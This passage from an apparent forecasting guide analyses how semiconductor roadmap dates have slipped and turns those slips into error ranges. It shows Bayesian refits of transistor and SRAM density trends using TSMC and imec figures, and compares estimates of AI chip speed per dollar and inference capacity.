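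### How the dates have slipped

ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) scheduled a metal half-pitch of 10 nanometres for 2021 and 6 nanometres for 2024. In 2025 the most advanced chips had a full metal pitch of about 22 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 11, according to benb's (2025) forum summary of imec's plans, *IMEC Roadmap to 2A on TechTechPotato*. The 2020 IRDS forecast of 10 nanometres for 2025 was much more accurate, though it was made only five years ahead.

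The IRDS's forecast for 8 nanometres has fared worse. The 2020 and 2022 editions both gave 2028, and the 2023 update kept the same tables. By late 2025, after a full edition, IRDS (2024), and a 2025 update, the date had moved to 2033, with 7 nanometres expected in 2034. The target was therefore eight years away in both 2020 and 2025. A date repeated across several editions is weak evidence that the work is on schedule, since the editors may have carried it over without reassessing it.

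The 2020 edition gave some warning by colour-coding each dimension according to whether manufacturers knew how to produce it. The 8-nanometre half-pitch was one of the few line widths it did not mark as having known solutions. Forecasters can use such labels to decide which dates need wider error ranges.

Density has probably fallen behind the roadmap by less than half-pitch has. The IRDS attributes the slower shrinking of pitches partly to better packaging and space-saving layouts. For example, moving the power lines to the back of a chip frees room on the front, so circuits can be closer together without smaller features.

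Predictions of when transistors will stop shrinking have also changed. Merritt (2017) reported in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* that the first IRDS papers expected traditional scaling to stop by about 2024, at a gate pitch of 24 nanometres. Three years later, the roadmap gave 2028 to 2031 and a gate pitch of 38 nanometres. Treating the later date alone as good news would be misleading, because the smallest size engineers expected to reach had also grown.

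Company schedules cover only a few years, but they slip too. TSMC moved its A16 process from 2026 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A TSMC executive said the process would still be ready in 2026 but customers would begin volume production in 2027, so whether this counts as a delay depends on which stage the forecaster records. Intel cancelled its 20A process, which was planned for 2024. Leaving out cancelled processes would make roadmaps look more reliable than they are.

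New manufacturing tools can take many years to reach high-volume production, so a tool's arrival is a poor guide to when chips made with it will go on sale. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints chip patterns with light of a very short wavelength, had been on roadmaps since 2001, but manufacturers began high-volume production with it only around 2019. The next version, High-NA EUV, prints finer lines. The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems forecast that chipmakers would have the machines in 2024 and might use them for 10-nanometre half-pitches in 2025. ASML shipped the first one to Intel for research in December 2023, but TSMC plans no process that needs High-NA EUV through 2029.

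### Imec's roadmap to 2041

Imec's 2026 roadmap runs from today's N2 generation to A2, around 2041, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026). The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but like the earlier names, these don't correspond to physical dimensions. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that all have the same height. Multiplying cell height by gate pitch gives an area that shrinks as logic density rises. The last column uses this area to compare each node with N2.

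| Node | Date | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5, and its reduction over the whole period raises density by only 23 percent. Reducing cell height raises density by a factor of 2.6. Much of that gain comes from the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which imec expects to introduce at A7. Logic circuits use transistors in pairs of opposite types, and a CFET stacks the two transistors in each pair.

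Even if every node arrives on time, density by this measure rises 3.2-fold in 12 years, doubling about every seven years. Mujtaba reports in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* that CFETs make logic 1.6 to 1.8 times as dense as the transistors they replace. The planned dimensions imply that A7 will be only 1.2 times as dense as A10, and that the gain over A10 won't reach 1.5 times until A5. A forecast that applied the full CFET gain in 2033 would therefore be ahead of imec's schedule.

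The table does not count whole tiers of circuits. Imec expects chips to become stacks after 2030, with logic, memory and power management on separate layers made by different processes. Anyone extending a density series into the 2030s has to state whether it counts the transistors in one layer or in all the layers over each square millimetre. Switching from the first count to the second partway through the series would look like a sudden acceleration.

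Imec has also pushed back its dates. eeNews Europe's *Imec charts path beyond 1nm* reported that imec's 2022 roadmap put A10 in 2028 and A2 in 2036. The dates are now about 2030 or 2031 for A10 and 2041 for A2. About half of A2's five-year delay comes from the delay to A10, and the rest comes from a slower pace afterwards, because the four steps from A10 to A2 now take about 10.5 years instead of eight. Mujtaba describes a second imec roadmap from 2026 that puts A7 in 2034 and A2 in 2043. Its dates mark the end of development, not the start of production, so the gap between the two schedules is larger than it looks.

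### Turning slips into an error distribution

A delay of two years means more for a target three years away than for one 15 years away. It is therefore better to measure how much the wait has stretched:

stretch factor = (actual or latest date − date of roadmap) / (planned date − date of roadmap)

A factor of 1 means that the target is on time, and 2 means that it takes twice as long as planned.

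| Target | Roadmap issued | Planned date | Actual or latest date | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 12 nm half-pitch | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 | 2.00 |
| IRDS, 8 nm half-pitch | 2020 | 2028 | 2033 | 1.63 |
| TSMC, A16 | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | 1.50 |
| Imec, A10 | 2022 | 2028 | 2030–31 | 1.42 |
| Imec, A2 | 2022 | 2036 | 2041 | 1.36 |
| Imec, A7 | 2025 | 2031 | 2033 | 1.33 |
| TSMC, A14 | 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 1.00 |

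The 2023 date in the first row is when TSMC began producing N3, which has a metal pitch of about 23 nanometres.

Stretch factors multiply the wait, so the forecaster works with their natural logarithms. These have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.21, and the mean corresponds to a typical factor of 1.43. For an 80 percent interval from seven values, the Student-*t* multiplier is 1.44. A further factor of √(1 + 1/7) allows for error in the mean:

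0.36 ± 1.44 × 0.21 × √(1 + 1/7) = 0.36 ± 0.32

Converting back gives stretch factors from about 1.04 to 2.0. Imec's 2026 roadmap schedules A7 for 2033, seven years away. Multiplying the seven-year wait by these factors gives an 80 percent interval from 2033 to 2040, with a central date of 2036. For A2, planned for 2041, the interval runs from 2042 to 2056, with a central date of about 2047.

The same factors turn the roadmap into a density forecast. If imec's planned growth takes 1.43 times as long, logic density in 2038 will be about 2.3 times today's level instead of 3.2 times, with an 80 percent interval from 1.8 to 3.1. This forecast accounts only for delays, not for the possibility that a node arrives with less density than planned or never arrives.

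Seven values make a small sample, and they are not independent. Three come from imec, and a shared problem such as a late tool can delay several targets at once. Only the ITRS target has been met. The other dates can still move, and most past revisions made them later, so the true factors are probably higher. TSMC's A14 looks on time partly because TSMC announced it only a year before the latest schedule.

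The industry has also moved faster than its roadmaps. The 1994 edition planned three years for each step, but manufacturers took two, a stretch factor of 0.67. Whether to include that case depends on whether such a pace could return, perhaps with money from AI. Including it lowers the typical factor to 1.3 and widens the 80 percent interval for A7 to 2031–2041.

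## Refitting the density forecast when new chips arrive

TSMC began volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025 (Silicon Semiconductor, *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*, 2026). Apple announced one of the first phone processors on N2, the A20 Pro, on 9 September 2026 (Electronics For You, *Apple A20 Pro Brings 2nm Process Technology To Phones*). Each new process lets a forecaster check the old density forecast and make a better one. Simply redrawing the trend line to pass near the latest chip hides how wrong the old forecast was and gives the newest figure too much weight.

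### The steps of a refit

A forecaster who has saved the old forecast and its data can refit it as follows:

1. Score the old forecast. Subtract the logarithm of the forecast from the logarithm of the actual value, and divide by the forecast's standard deviation. Scores beyond ±1.28 and ±1.96 are outside the 80 and 95 percent intervals.
2. Add the new points, with the same measure, chip selection and dating rule as before.
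3. Re-estimate the drift by weighing the old estimate against the growth in the new data.
4. Re-estimate the volatility from the old and new changes together.
5. Publish the old and new versions with the score. If some older figures have changed too, publish a third version with only those corrections.

One bad score is weak evidence that the model is wrong. A run of misses on the same side suggests that its drift is wrong, and large misses on both sides suggest that its volatility is too low.

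The volatility needs a small adjustment, because new processes arrive every two or three years and yearly shocks add up in between. If a step lasts *g* years, its variance is *gK*², so

estimated *K*² = sum of [(log change − drift × *g*)² / *g*] / (number of steps − 1)

### How much weight one new process deserves

Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. The belief, called the prior, is here a normal distribution for the drift. The forecaster averages the prior drift and the drift in the new data, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

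updated drift = (*P* × prior drift + *D* × new drift) / (*P* + *D*)

The updated drift has a standard deviation of 1/√(*P* + *D*), where *P* = 1/*s*², *D* = *m*/*K*², *s* is the prior's standard deviation and *m* is the number of yearly changes.

Suppose 37 yearly changes in density give a drift of 0.30, which is a doubling every 2.3 years, and a volatility of 0.15. The standard deviation of the drift is then 0.15/√37, or 0.025. A new process arrives two years after the last one and is only 15 percent denser, which is growth of 0.07 a year. Weighting the two growth rates by their precision, which is 1,644 for the record and 89 for the two new years, gives an updated drift of 0.288, or a doubling every 2.4 years.

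One disappointing manufacturing process is seldom reason to abandon a growth rate estimated from a long record. Average annual growth over two years has a standard deviation of 0.11, so chance alone can easily move it by a third of the old drift. Density also rises in jumps, so a record that ends just before a release makes progress look slower than one that ends just after.

But this calculation assumes that all 37 years had the same drift and that it still applies. If the rate may have changed, the old record is less reliable and the prior should be wider. With a volatility of 0.15, a prior standard deviation of 0.10 carries only as much weight as 2.25 years of new data. The same disappointing process would then cut the estimated drift to 0.19 and lengthen the doubling time to 3.6 years. The width of the prior reflects a judgement about how likely the trend is to have changed, and it often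 affects the result more than the new chip does.

### TSMC's density gains since N5

TSMC publishes density gains for a chip that mixes logic, SRAM and analog circuits. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* reports gains of about 30 percent from N5 to N3, 15 percent from N3 to N2 and 7 to 10 percent for A16. The later gains in the table come from Silicon Semiconductor and from *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), IT之家's Chinese news report on a TSMC conference paper.

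| Process | Compared with | Chip density gain | Volume production | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | N5 | 1.3× | 2023 | in products |
| N2 | N3E | 1.15× | 2025 | in products |
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 | announced |
| A14 | N2 | about 1.2× | 2028 | announced |
| A13 | A14 | about 1.06× | 2029 | announced |

Each gain in the third column is relative to the process in the second. N3E is a revised version of N3, and N2P is a revised version of N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* lists a further revision, N3P, as 4 percent denser than N3E, so a company moving from N3P to N2 gains only about 11 percent in density. A14's 20 percent gain is over N2, so a forecaster who multiplies it by A16's gain counts part of the progress twice.

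In the interview, TSMC's Kevin Zhang said that density was still rising by roughly 20 percent per generation and that he expected this to continue beyond A14. That is consistent with the gains of 30, 15 and 20 percent, which multiply to 1.79, or an average of 21 percent per step. But those three steps take about eight years, from 2020 to 2028. At 20 percent every 2.7 years, density doubles about once a decade. To double it every two years with steps of that size, TSMC would need a new generation about every six months.

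All these figures come from the manufacturer. Scotten Jones, an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, complained in *IEDM 2025* (2025) that TSMC's main N2 paper had no transistor dimensions, no SRAM cell size and only relative graphs. A graph in TSMC's talk implied a 55 percent improvement in power efficiency from N3 to N2, although the company had announced 30 percent, and the final paper omitted that graph. TechInsights had measured N3E in detail, but it had to estimate N2 by multiplying those measurements by TSMC's ratio. The same shortcut had led analysts to overstate N5's density.

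The A20 Pro could show how much N2 increases transistor density, but the data available so far are insufficient. *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) gives the release date as 18 September 2026 and leaves the transistor count blank. Schilling, in *Apple A20 Pro*, reports that the chip has more units than its predecessor, the A19 Pro, but is the same size. The dimensions given with his photograph are 8.00 by 12.35 millimetres, or about 99 square millimetres. Notebookcheck lists seven graphics cores and 2 MB more cache for the efficiency cores, based on a leaked photograph of the circuit. More circuitry in the same area suggests that density has risen, but nobody can work out by how much without a transistor count or microscope measurements like those for N5. N2's 15 percent should therefore be labelled "claimed".

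### Why SRAM got denser at N2 without smaller cells

SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since N5 in 2020, as Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) notes. Yet reports about N2 announced a breakthrough. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported that the area of a cell had fallen 17 percent, from 0.021 square micrometres to about 0.0175.

TSMC's later figures contradict this. In TSMC's *Memory*, the summary of its 2025 conference paper gives a cell size of 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on N5 and N3E. It also gives a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous process. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives the same cell size and a density gain of 12 percent.

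Density rose because an SRAM block contains both cells and the circuits around its edge that read and write them. Jones suggests multiplying the block's density by the area of a cell to get the share of the block that cells fill.

| Process | Cell area (µm²) | Block density (Mb/mm²) | Share filled by cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 0.0270 | 25.0 | 68% |
| N3 | 0.0199 | 33.55 | 67% |
| N3E | 0.0210 | 31.8 | 67% |
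| N2 | 0.0210 | 38.1 | 80% |

*Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) explains how TSMC raised the share. Each column of memory cells is connected to a wire called a bitline. Every idle cell leaks a little current onto the bitline, and too much leakage would mask the signal from the cell being read. N2's new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when switched on, so TSMC could put 512 cells on a bitline instead of 256. It then needed fewer read and write circuits for the same amount of memory.

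Judging from the table, someone probably calculated the figure of 0.0175 square micrometres from the density, assuming that cells still filled only 67 percent of the block. At that share, a density of 38 megabits per square millimetre would require cells of about 0.0176 square micrometres.

The gain at N2 also depends on the baseline. It is 20 percent over the 31.8 megabits listed for N3E, 14 percent over N3, and 10 percent in TSMC's own comparison. Intel reported a gain of up to 23 percent for its competing 18A process, according to IEEE Spectrum, but its densest block only matches TSMC's 38.1 megabits. Intel's gain is larger mostly because it started from a lower density, so a series of the densest SRAM in production should record TSMC's gain instead.

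The improvement at N2 is real, but the same method could raise density by only another 25 percent, even if cells filled the whole block. Any larger gain needs smaller cells, which TSMC now promises for A14. IT之家 reports a cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, at least 19 percent smaller than N2's. At that size, cell density would still have risen by an average of only 2.6 percent a year over the eight years from N5 to A14, or a doubling every 26 years.

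A forecaster who entered 0.0175 for N2 would see a large advance in 2025 and almost none in 2028. With the correct figure, cell size does not change until A14.

### A worked update from N5 to N2

Take a forecast from 2020 with a prior drift of 0.30 a year, a standard deviation of 0.10 for that drift and a volatility of 0.15. These values are illustrative, but the drift is close to the historical rate. Over five years, the central forecast was a rise of 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 in the logarithm, or 4.5-fold. The variance of the forecast error was

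5 × 0.15² + 5² × 0.10² = 0.36

and its square root, the standard deviation, was 0.60.

From N5 to N2, mixed-chip density rose by a factor of 1.3 × 1.15 = 1.495, which has a natural logarithm of 0.40. The score is (0.40 − 1.5) / 0.60, or −1.8. The result fell below the 80 percent interval, which ran from 2.1-fold to 9.7-fold, but just inside the 95 percent interval, which started at 1.4-fold.

The update then takes four lines:

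1. The drift in the new data is 0.40 / 5 = 0.080 a year.
2. The prior has a precision of 1 / 0.10² = 100, and the new data have a precision of 5 / 0.15² = 222.
3. The updated drift is (100 × 0.30 + 222 × 0.080) / 322 = 0.149.
4. Its standard deviation is 1 / √322 = 0.056.

Adding the new chips raises the estimated doubling time for density from 2.3 years to 4.7, with an 80 percent interval of 3.2 to 9.0 years. The new data alone would give 8.6 years. The central forecast for growth over ten years falls from 20-fold to 4.4-fold. Its 80 percent interval was 4.9-fold to 83-fold and is now 1.7-fold to 11-fold. The chance that density will double every two years on average over the coming decade falls from about one in three to well under 1 percent.

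The volatility should stay at 0.15 for now, because two rounded ratios from one company are too little data to choose between two very different new estimates. The steps to N3E and N2 give a volatility of only 0.02 when measured around their own average, because both were slow by about the same amount, but 0.35 when measured around the old drift of 0.30. Using 0.02 would make the new data look extremely precise and push the doubling time to 8.4 years.

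The prior in this example was wide. With a narrower prior based on the long record, with a standard deviation of 0.025, the update would have moved the doubling time only from 2.3 years to 2.5. But the new data would also have been stronger evidence against that prior. The old forecast would have scored −3.1, a miss that should happen about once in a thousand forecasts. Allowing for delayed shocks, with θ at 0.63, improves the score to −2.3, which is still outside the 95 percent interval.

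Allowing for an explicit break in the growth rate resolves this conflict better than a compromise between the two rates. Suppose that before N3 the forecaster gave a 10 percent chance that growth had slowed from 0.30 to 0.10 a year. The five years of new data are about 200 times as likely at the slower rate, which raises the probability of a slowdown to 96 percent. With delayed shocks, the ratio is about 16 and the probability is 64 percent. These figures favor the slowdown, because the rate of 0.10 was chosen after looking at the data. Even so, two weak processes in a row can make a break likely when a single one would leave more doubt.

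### Changing the start date and the measure

Starting from N5 also affects the result. N7 entered production in 2018, two years before N5, and the step between them was larger. Logic became 1.52 times as dense, not 1.8 times as TSMC claimed, and SRAM cells became 1.29 times as dense. For a chip with TSMC's mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, overall density rose about 1.31-fold, assuming the analog part did not shrink.

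| New data | Total growth | Years | Drift in new data | Updated drift | Updated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N2, production dates | 1.50× | 5 | 0.080 | 0.149 | 4.7 years |
| N5 to N2, first Apple chips | 1.50× | 6 | 0.067 | 0.131 | 5.3 years |
| N7 to N2, mixed chip throughout | 1.96× | 7 | 0.096 | 0.146 | 4.8 years |
| N7 to N2, measured logic gain for N5 | 2.27× | 7 | 0.117 | 0.162 | 4.3 years |
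| N7 to N2, claimed logic gain for N5 | 2.69× | 7 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 3.9 years |

Without a prior, starting at N7 instead of N5 shortens the doubling time from 8.6 years to 7.2 on the mixed-chip measure. After the update the difference almost disappears, because the longer record shows faster growth but also leaves the optimistic prior with less weight. The last two rows switch from logic to mixed chips partway through, which changes the estimate more than the start date does. The second row uses the same chips as the first but dates them by Apple's releases in September 2020 and September 2026.

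A forecaster who starts at N7 also has to use a prior based only on data through N7. Otherwise, the forecaster counts the step from N7 to N5 twice, once in the prior and once in the update.

The claimed ratios deserve less weight than measurements. TSMC's claimed ratio for N5 differed from the measured one by 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. If the claims for N3E and N2 each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.17, the variance of the new drift rises from 0.0045 to 0.0068. The updated drift becomes 0.169 and the doubling time 4.1 years. This calculation treats errors in either direction as equally likely, although TSMC's N5 claim overstated progress.

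The mixed-chip figures also understate progress in logic. If neither SRAM nor analog circuits shrank between N5 and N3E, logic would have had to become 1.86 times as dense to produce the 1.3-fold gain. For N2, with SRAM 10 percent denser and analog unchanged, logic would have had to become 1.26 times as dense. These two gains imply a drift of 0.17 a year for logic and an updated doubling time of 3.3 years. Analog circuits probably shrank somewhat, so this growth rate is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, but it is still below the old trend.

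### Keeping announced processes out of the data

*TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC has released a nearly final design kit for A14, and IT之家 reports that devices and yields are on track for 2028. Both reports make A14 more likely to arrive on time, but its density is still a target. Adding that figure to the record now would mean treating a company's plan as an observation, and roadmap dates often slip.

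The announcement is more useful as a scenario. If A14 arrives in 2028 with 20 percent more density than N2, the drift over those three years will be 0.061 a year. Adding those years to the earlier update would lower the estimated drift from 0.149 to 0.123 and lengthen the doubling time from 4.7 years to 5.6, so forecast growth would slow even if TSMC delivered the promised gain. At a drift of 0.149, density should rise 1.56-fold in those three years, with an 80 percent interval from 1.05 to 2.3. The promised 1.2-fold gain is inside that interval but well below its centre.

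A forecaster can also check whether the figures in an announcement are consistent. Silicon Semiconductor reports that A14 makes logic 1.23 times as dense, and a cell of 0.017 square micrometres would make SRAM 1.24 times as dense. If analog density stayed the same, the mixed chip would become 1.18 times as dense, close to TSMC's "about 20 percent". Unlike N3E, A14 is meant to improve logic and SRAM density by similar amounts, so its gain for a whole chip should depend less on how much SRAM the chip contains.

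A13, planned for 2029, takes up about 6 percent less area than A14. If both arrive on schedule, density will have risen 1.28-fold in the four years after N2, again about 0.06 a year. TSMC has also demonstrated SRAM cells about 30 percent smaller than comparable ones by stacking transistors in pairs. A demonstration doesn't belong in a production series, but it is a reason not to assume that SRAM has stopped shrinking for good.

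### Veedrac's forecast, four years later

Veedrac's 2021 essay shows how a refit works for a published forecast. It plotted about 50 years of leading chips and found that density had doubled every 2.5 years with little deviation. The essay also gave the total rise as more than 30-million-fold, but 50 years at that rate is 20 doublings, or about a million-fold. The first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres, so the million-fold figure is roughly right and the doubling time is sound.

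In the essay, Veedrac argued that people had wrongly predicted the end of this trend many times and that it should remain the default expectation. Veedrac inferred from the industry roadmap that density would reach about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028, roughly 20 times that of graphics chips when the essay was written. Part of this 20-fold difference came from comparing the roadmap's densest circuits with the average density of a graphics chip. The forecast density is 7.5 times that of Apple's N5 chips. If TSMC's ratios hold for such chips, A14 will reach about 240 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028, a quarter of the forecast. Veedrac had warned that many of the figures were rough estimates.

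Veedrac's forecast had no interval, so we can't score it as in step 1. When a commenter asked for an explicit probability distribution, Veedrac replied that the hedging reflected real uncertainty and that progress would probably match the roadmap until 2028. The central estimate was too high, but we can't tell whether a result this low should have surprised Veedrac.

In a retrospective about four years later, Veedrac wrote that logic was still getting denser, as the essay had expected, and that DRAM had kept up its slow pace, which was better than expected. Veedrac's main regret was about SRAM: "I absolutely should have clocked how critical the SRAM wall was going to be." The retrospective put the SRAM gain at N2 and Intel's 18A at just under 20 percent, which Veedrac considered small after such a long gap. TSMC's cell had not shrunk at all, so this criticism was if anything too mild.

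The retrospective also contains a mistake that matters for a refit. It gives the density of Apple's M1, a 2020 computer chip, as 227, evidently in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The M1 has 16 billion transistors on about 119 square millimetres, so its density is about 134 million per square millimetre, the same as that of Apple's A14 phone chip, which is made on the same process.

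Veedrac estimated that N3 chips had raised the highest density by about 35 percent, from the M1's 134 million transistors per square millimetre to 181 million. A forecaster who kept the incorrect starting figure of 227 million would instead record a 20 percent fall. That figure also makes the M1 look unusually advanced. A trend line that starts at the first microprocessor and doubles every 2.5 years reaches about 150 million in 2020, so the M1 was slightly below the trend.

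Veedrac found the evidence compatible with both views, though it "certainly favours Moore hitting issues". Density was below the trend, but that had often been true before a major new process, and no N2 chips were on sale yet. The roadmap's delays were also ambiguous, because shrinking could have reached a plateau or just become less urgent.

N2 chips are now on sale, which removes one reason for waiting to refit the forecast. If density had doubled every 2.5 years from the M1 onward, it would have risen fourfold by 2025. It actually rose 35 percent, so the trend was about 3 times the actual density. By September 2026 the trend required a 5.3-fold rise, and even with N2's claimed 15 percent increase, the gap had widened to about 3.4 times.

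## Refitting forecasts of processor performance and price

Transistor density has grown slowly since 2020, but AI chips' speed per dollar still rises each year, and recent estimates of that growth are higher than earlier ones. Epoch AI now puts it at 49 percent a year, at which rate a dollar would buy 54 times as much speed after ten years. Its 2022 estimate implied about 17 times as much. Before adopting the higher rate, a forecaster should find out how much of the increase comes from better chips and how much from a new way of measuring them.

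### Five estimates of the growth rate

The 2022 estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, was that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 models common in machine learning, but Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time, and considered about 2.5 years more reliable. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) then found a doubling time of 2.1 years for 33 AI chips, also at 32 bits. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) gave a slower rate of around 30 percent a year, which Epoch AI later revised to 37 percent. The 49 percent figure replaced that in 2026.

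| Estimate | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Interval for doubling time | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33% | 2.5 years | 2.2–2.7 (95%) | 17× |
| 2023 | 39% | 2.1 years | 1.6–2.9 (90%) | 27× |
| October 2024 | about 30% | 2.6 years | not given | 14× |
| Later revision | 37% | 2.2 years | 1.9–2.6 (90%) | 23× |
| 2026 | 49% | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 (90%) | 54× |

The 2022 and 2023 trend lines counted each chip model once, however many units it sold. The 2026 estimate instead divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them:

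speed per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

This average can rise even when no better chip appears, because buyers may switch to a good chip that already exists. Google's TPU v6e, an AI chip that entered the series in the third quarter of 2024, still had the highest speed per dollar at the end of 2025. A series tracking only the best available chip would therefore have been flat over those five quarters, while the average for all purchases rose 2.2-fold. The TPU's lead is partly due to Epoch AI's pricing method, which uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for Google's chips but what customers pay Nvidia for Nvidia's.

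The new measure also multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits, to adjust for number format. This cancels the gain from switching to shorter numbers only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, and both come to about 15,800 after the adjustment. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's newer B300 at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which adjusts to 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's figure. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300, a version of the same chip, is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Rating each chip in its best format therefore shows about a third more progress than comparing them in 8-bit.

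Inflation matters much less. The series uses constant 2025 dollars, and without that correction growth would be 45 percent a year instead of 49.

The period covered is short, from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, but a longer comparison under the new measure gives the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years. This suggests that much of the change from 2.2 years to 1.7 comes from the new measure and not from a recent acceleration. However, the longer comparison uses only two chips, and it includes the large gain from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced after the P100.

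The intervals for the last two estimates overlap between 1.9 and 2.3 years. A better test is to compare their drifts, which are 0.315 and 0.399. The intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.030 and 0.061, so if the estimates are independent, the difference between the drifts has a standard deviation of 0.068. The difference of 0.084 is 1.2 times that, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time.

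The two estimates measure different quantities, so weighting them by precision to get a combined doubling time of 2.1 years would not be valid. A forecaster should calculate the old and new measures for the same chips before deciding that progress has sped up.

### Twelve quarters and one new generation

Speed per dollar grew unevenly over the three years. It rose by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. These two chips accounted for none of the spending in the second quarter of 2024 and 79 percent in the last quarter of 2025. By then the switch was well advanced, and average speed per dollar rose by only 2 or 3 percent that quarter.

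A forecaster who fitted the trend in mid-2024 would have found a doubling time of about 12 years and expected a 9 percent rise by the end of 2025. The actual rise was 2.4-fold. This was also outside the 95 percent random-walk interval, which ended at about a 1.9-fold rise even with corrections for the short record and delayed shocks, because small quarterly changes up to mid-2024 had kept the estimated volatility low. Starting the fit in mid-2024 would have forecast too much growth, since a doubling every year means 1,024-fold growth in a decade.

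Epoch AI estimated its interval by bootstrapping. A simple bootstrap draws quarters at random from the record, with repeats allowed, fits a line to each draw and takes the interval from the spread of the slopes. This method assumes that the quarters are independent, as does the usual regression formula, which gives a 90 percent interval of 36 to 64 percent a year, almost identical to the published 36 to 66 percent.

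The data lie above the fitted line for the first two quarters, below it for the next six and above it throughout 2025. The correlation between successive deviations is about 0.65. A generation of chips takes more than a year to displace the last one, so the 12 quarters mostly record one such change. Because neighbouring quarters are not separate evidence, the published interval is probably too narrow.

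The random walk with drift gives an idea of how much too narrow that interval is. It estimates growth of 40 percent a year, or a doubling time of about 2.1 years, which is close to the older estimate. Its 90 percent interval runs from 14 to 73 percent a year, or doubling times from 5.4 down to 1.3 years. The slow end looks unlikely given the 37-fold gain since 2016. Data from two more generations of chips would narrow the range far more than another dozen quarters dominated by Blackwell.

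### Measuring chips by the work they do

Peak speed also leaves out much of what determines how many users a chip can serve. A trained language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, and its arithmetic units are often idle until these data arrive. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled only about every four years from 2010 to 2023, much more slowly than their speed did.

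In November 2026 the group therefore introduced its Inference Performance Index. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) presents the index as a way to include memory and communication between chips. It estimates how much agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps) a chip can handle, in GB300 equivalents. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 by this measure, ten times the gain in 8-bit speed.

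A gain this large can arise when a model's parameters nearly fill the older system's memory. Suppose the parameters take up 600 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 5 gigabytes per chip for conversations. A rack of 72 GB300s, with about 268 gigabytes each, has about 260 gigabytes per chip left over, or 52 times as much. Doubling the rack's memory would only about double the space for conversations, because the parameters take up so little of the rack's memory.

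The size of the group affects a chip's capacity in the index, even when the silicon is the same. The index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight.

Inference capacity also depends on how fast each user expects an answer. Nexithon Technologies describes a test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The system produced about 48,900 tokens per second when handling 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user, and 804 tokens per second when handling five, or 161 per user. Software and storage also affect the result. In a test by WEKA and Nebius, adding a shared store for earlier context raised the output of the same eight chips 3.7-fold. A forecaster who mixes results from different test conditions can therefore record many years' worth of progress even if the chips have not changed.

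Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures growth in price-performance. Inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity grew about 1.8-fold, but a single year that includes the switch to large racks is a poor basis for a trend. The index of inference capacity suits forecasts of how many AI agents a stock of chips can run. FLOP/s is still the natural unit for forecasting how much arithmetic a training run can do, with a separate estimate of how much of the peak developers can use.

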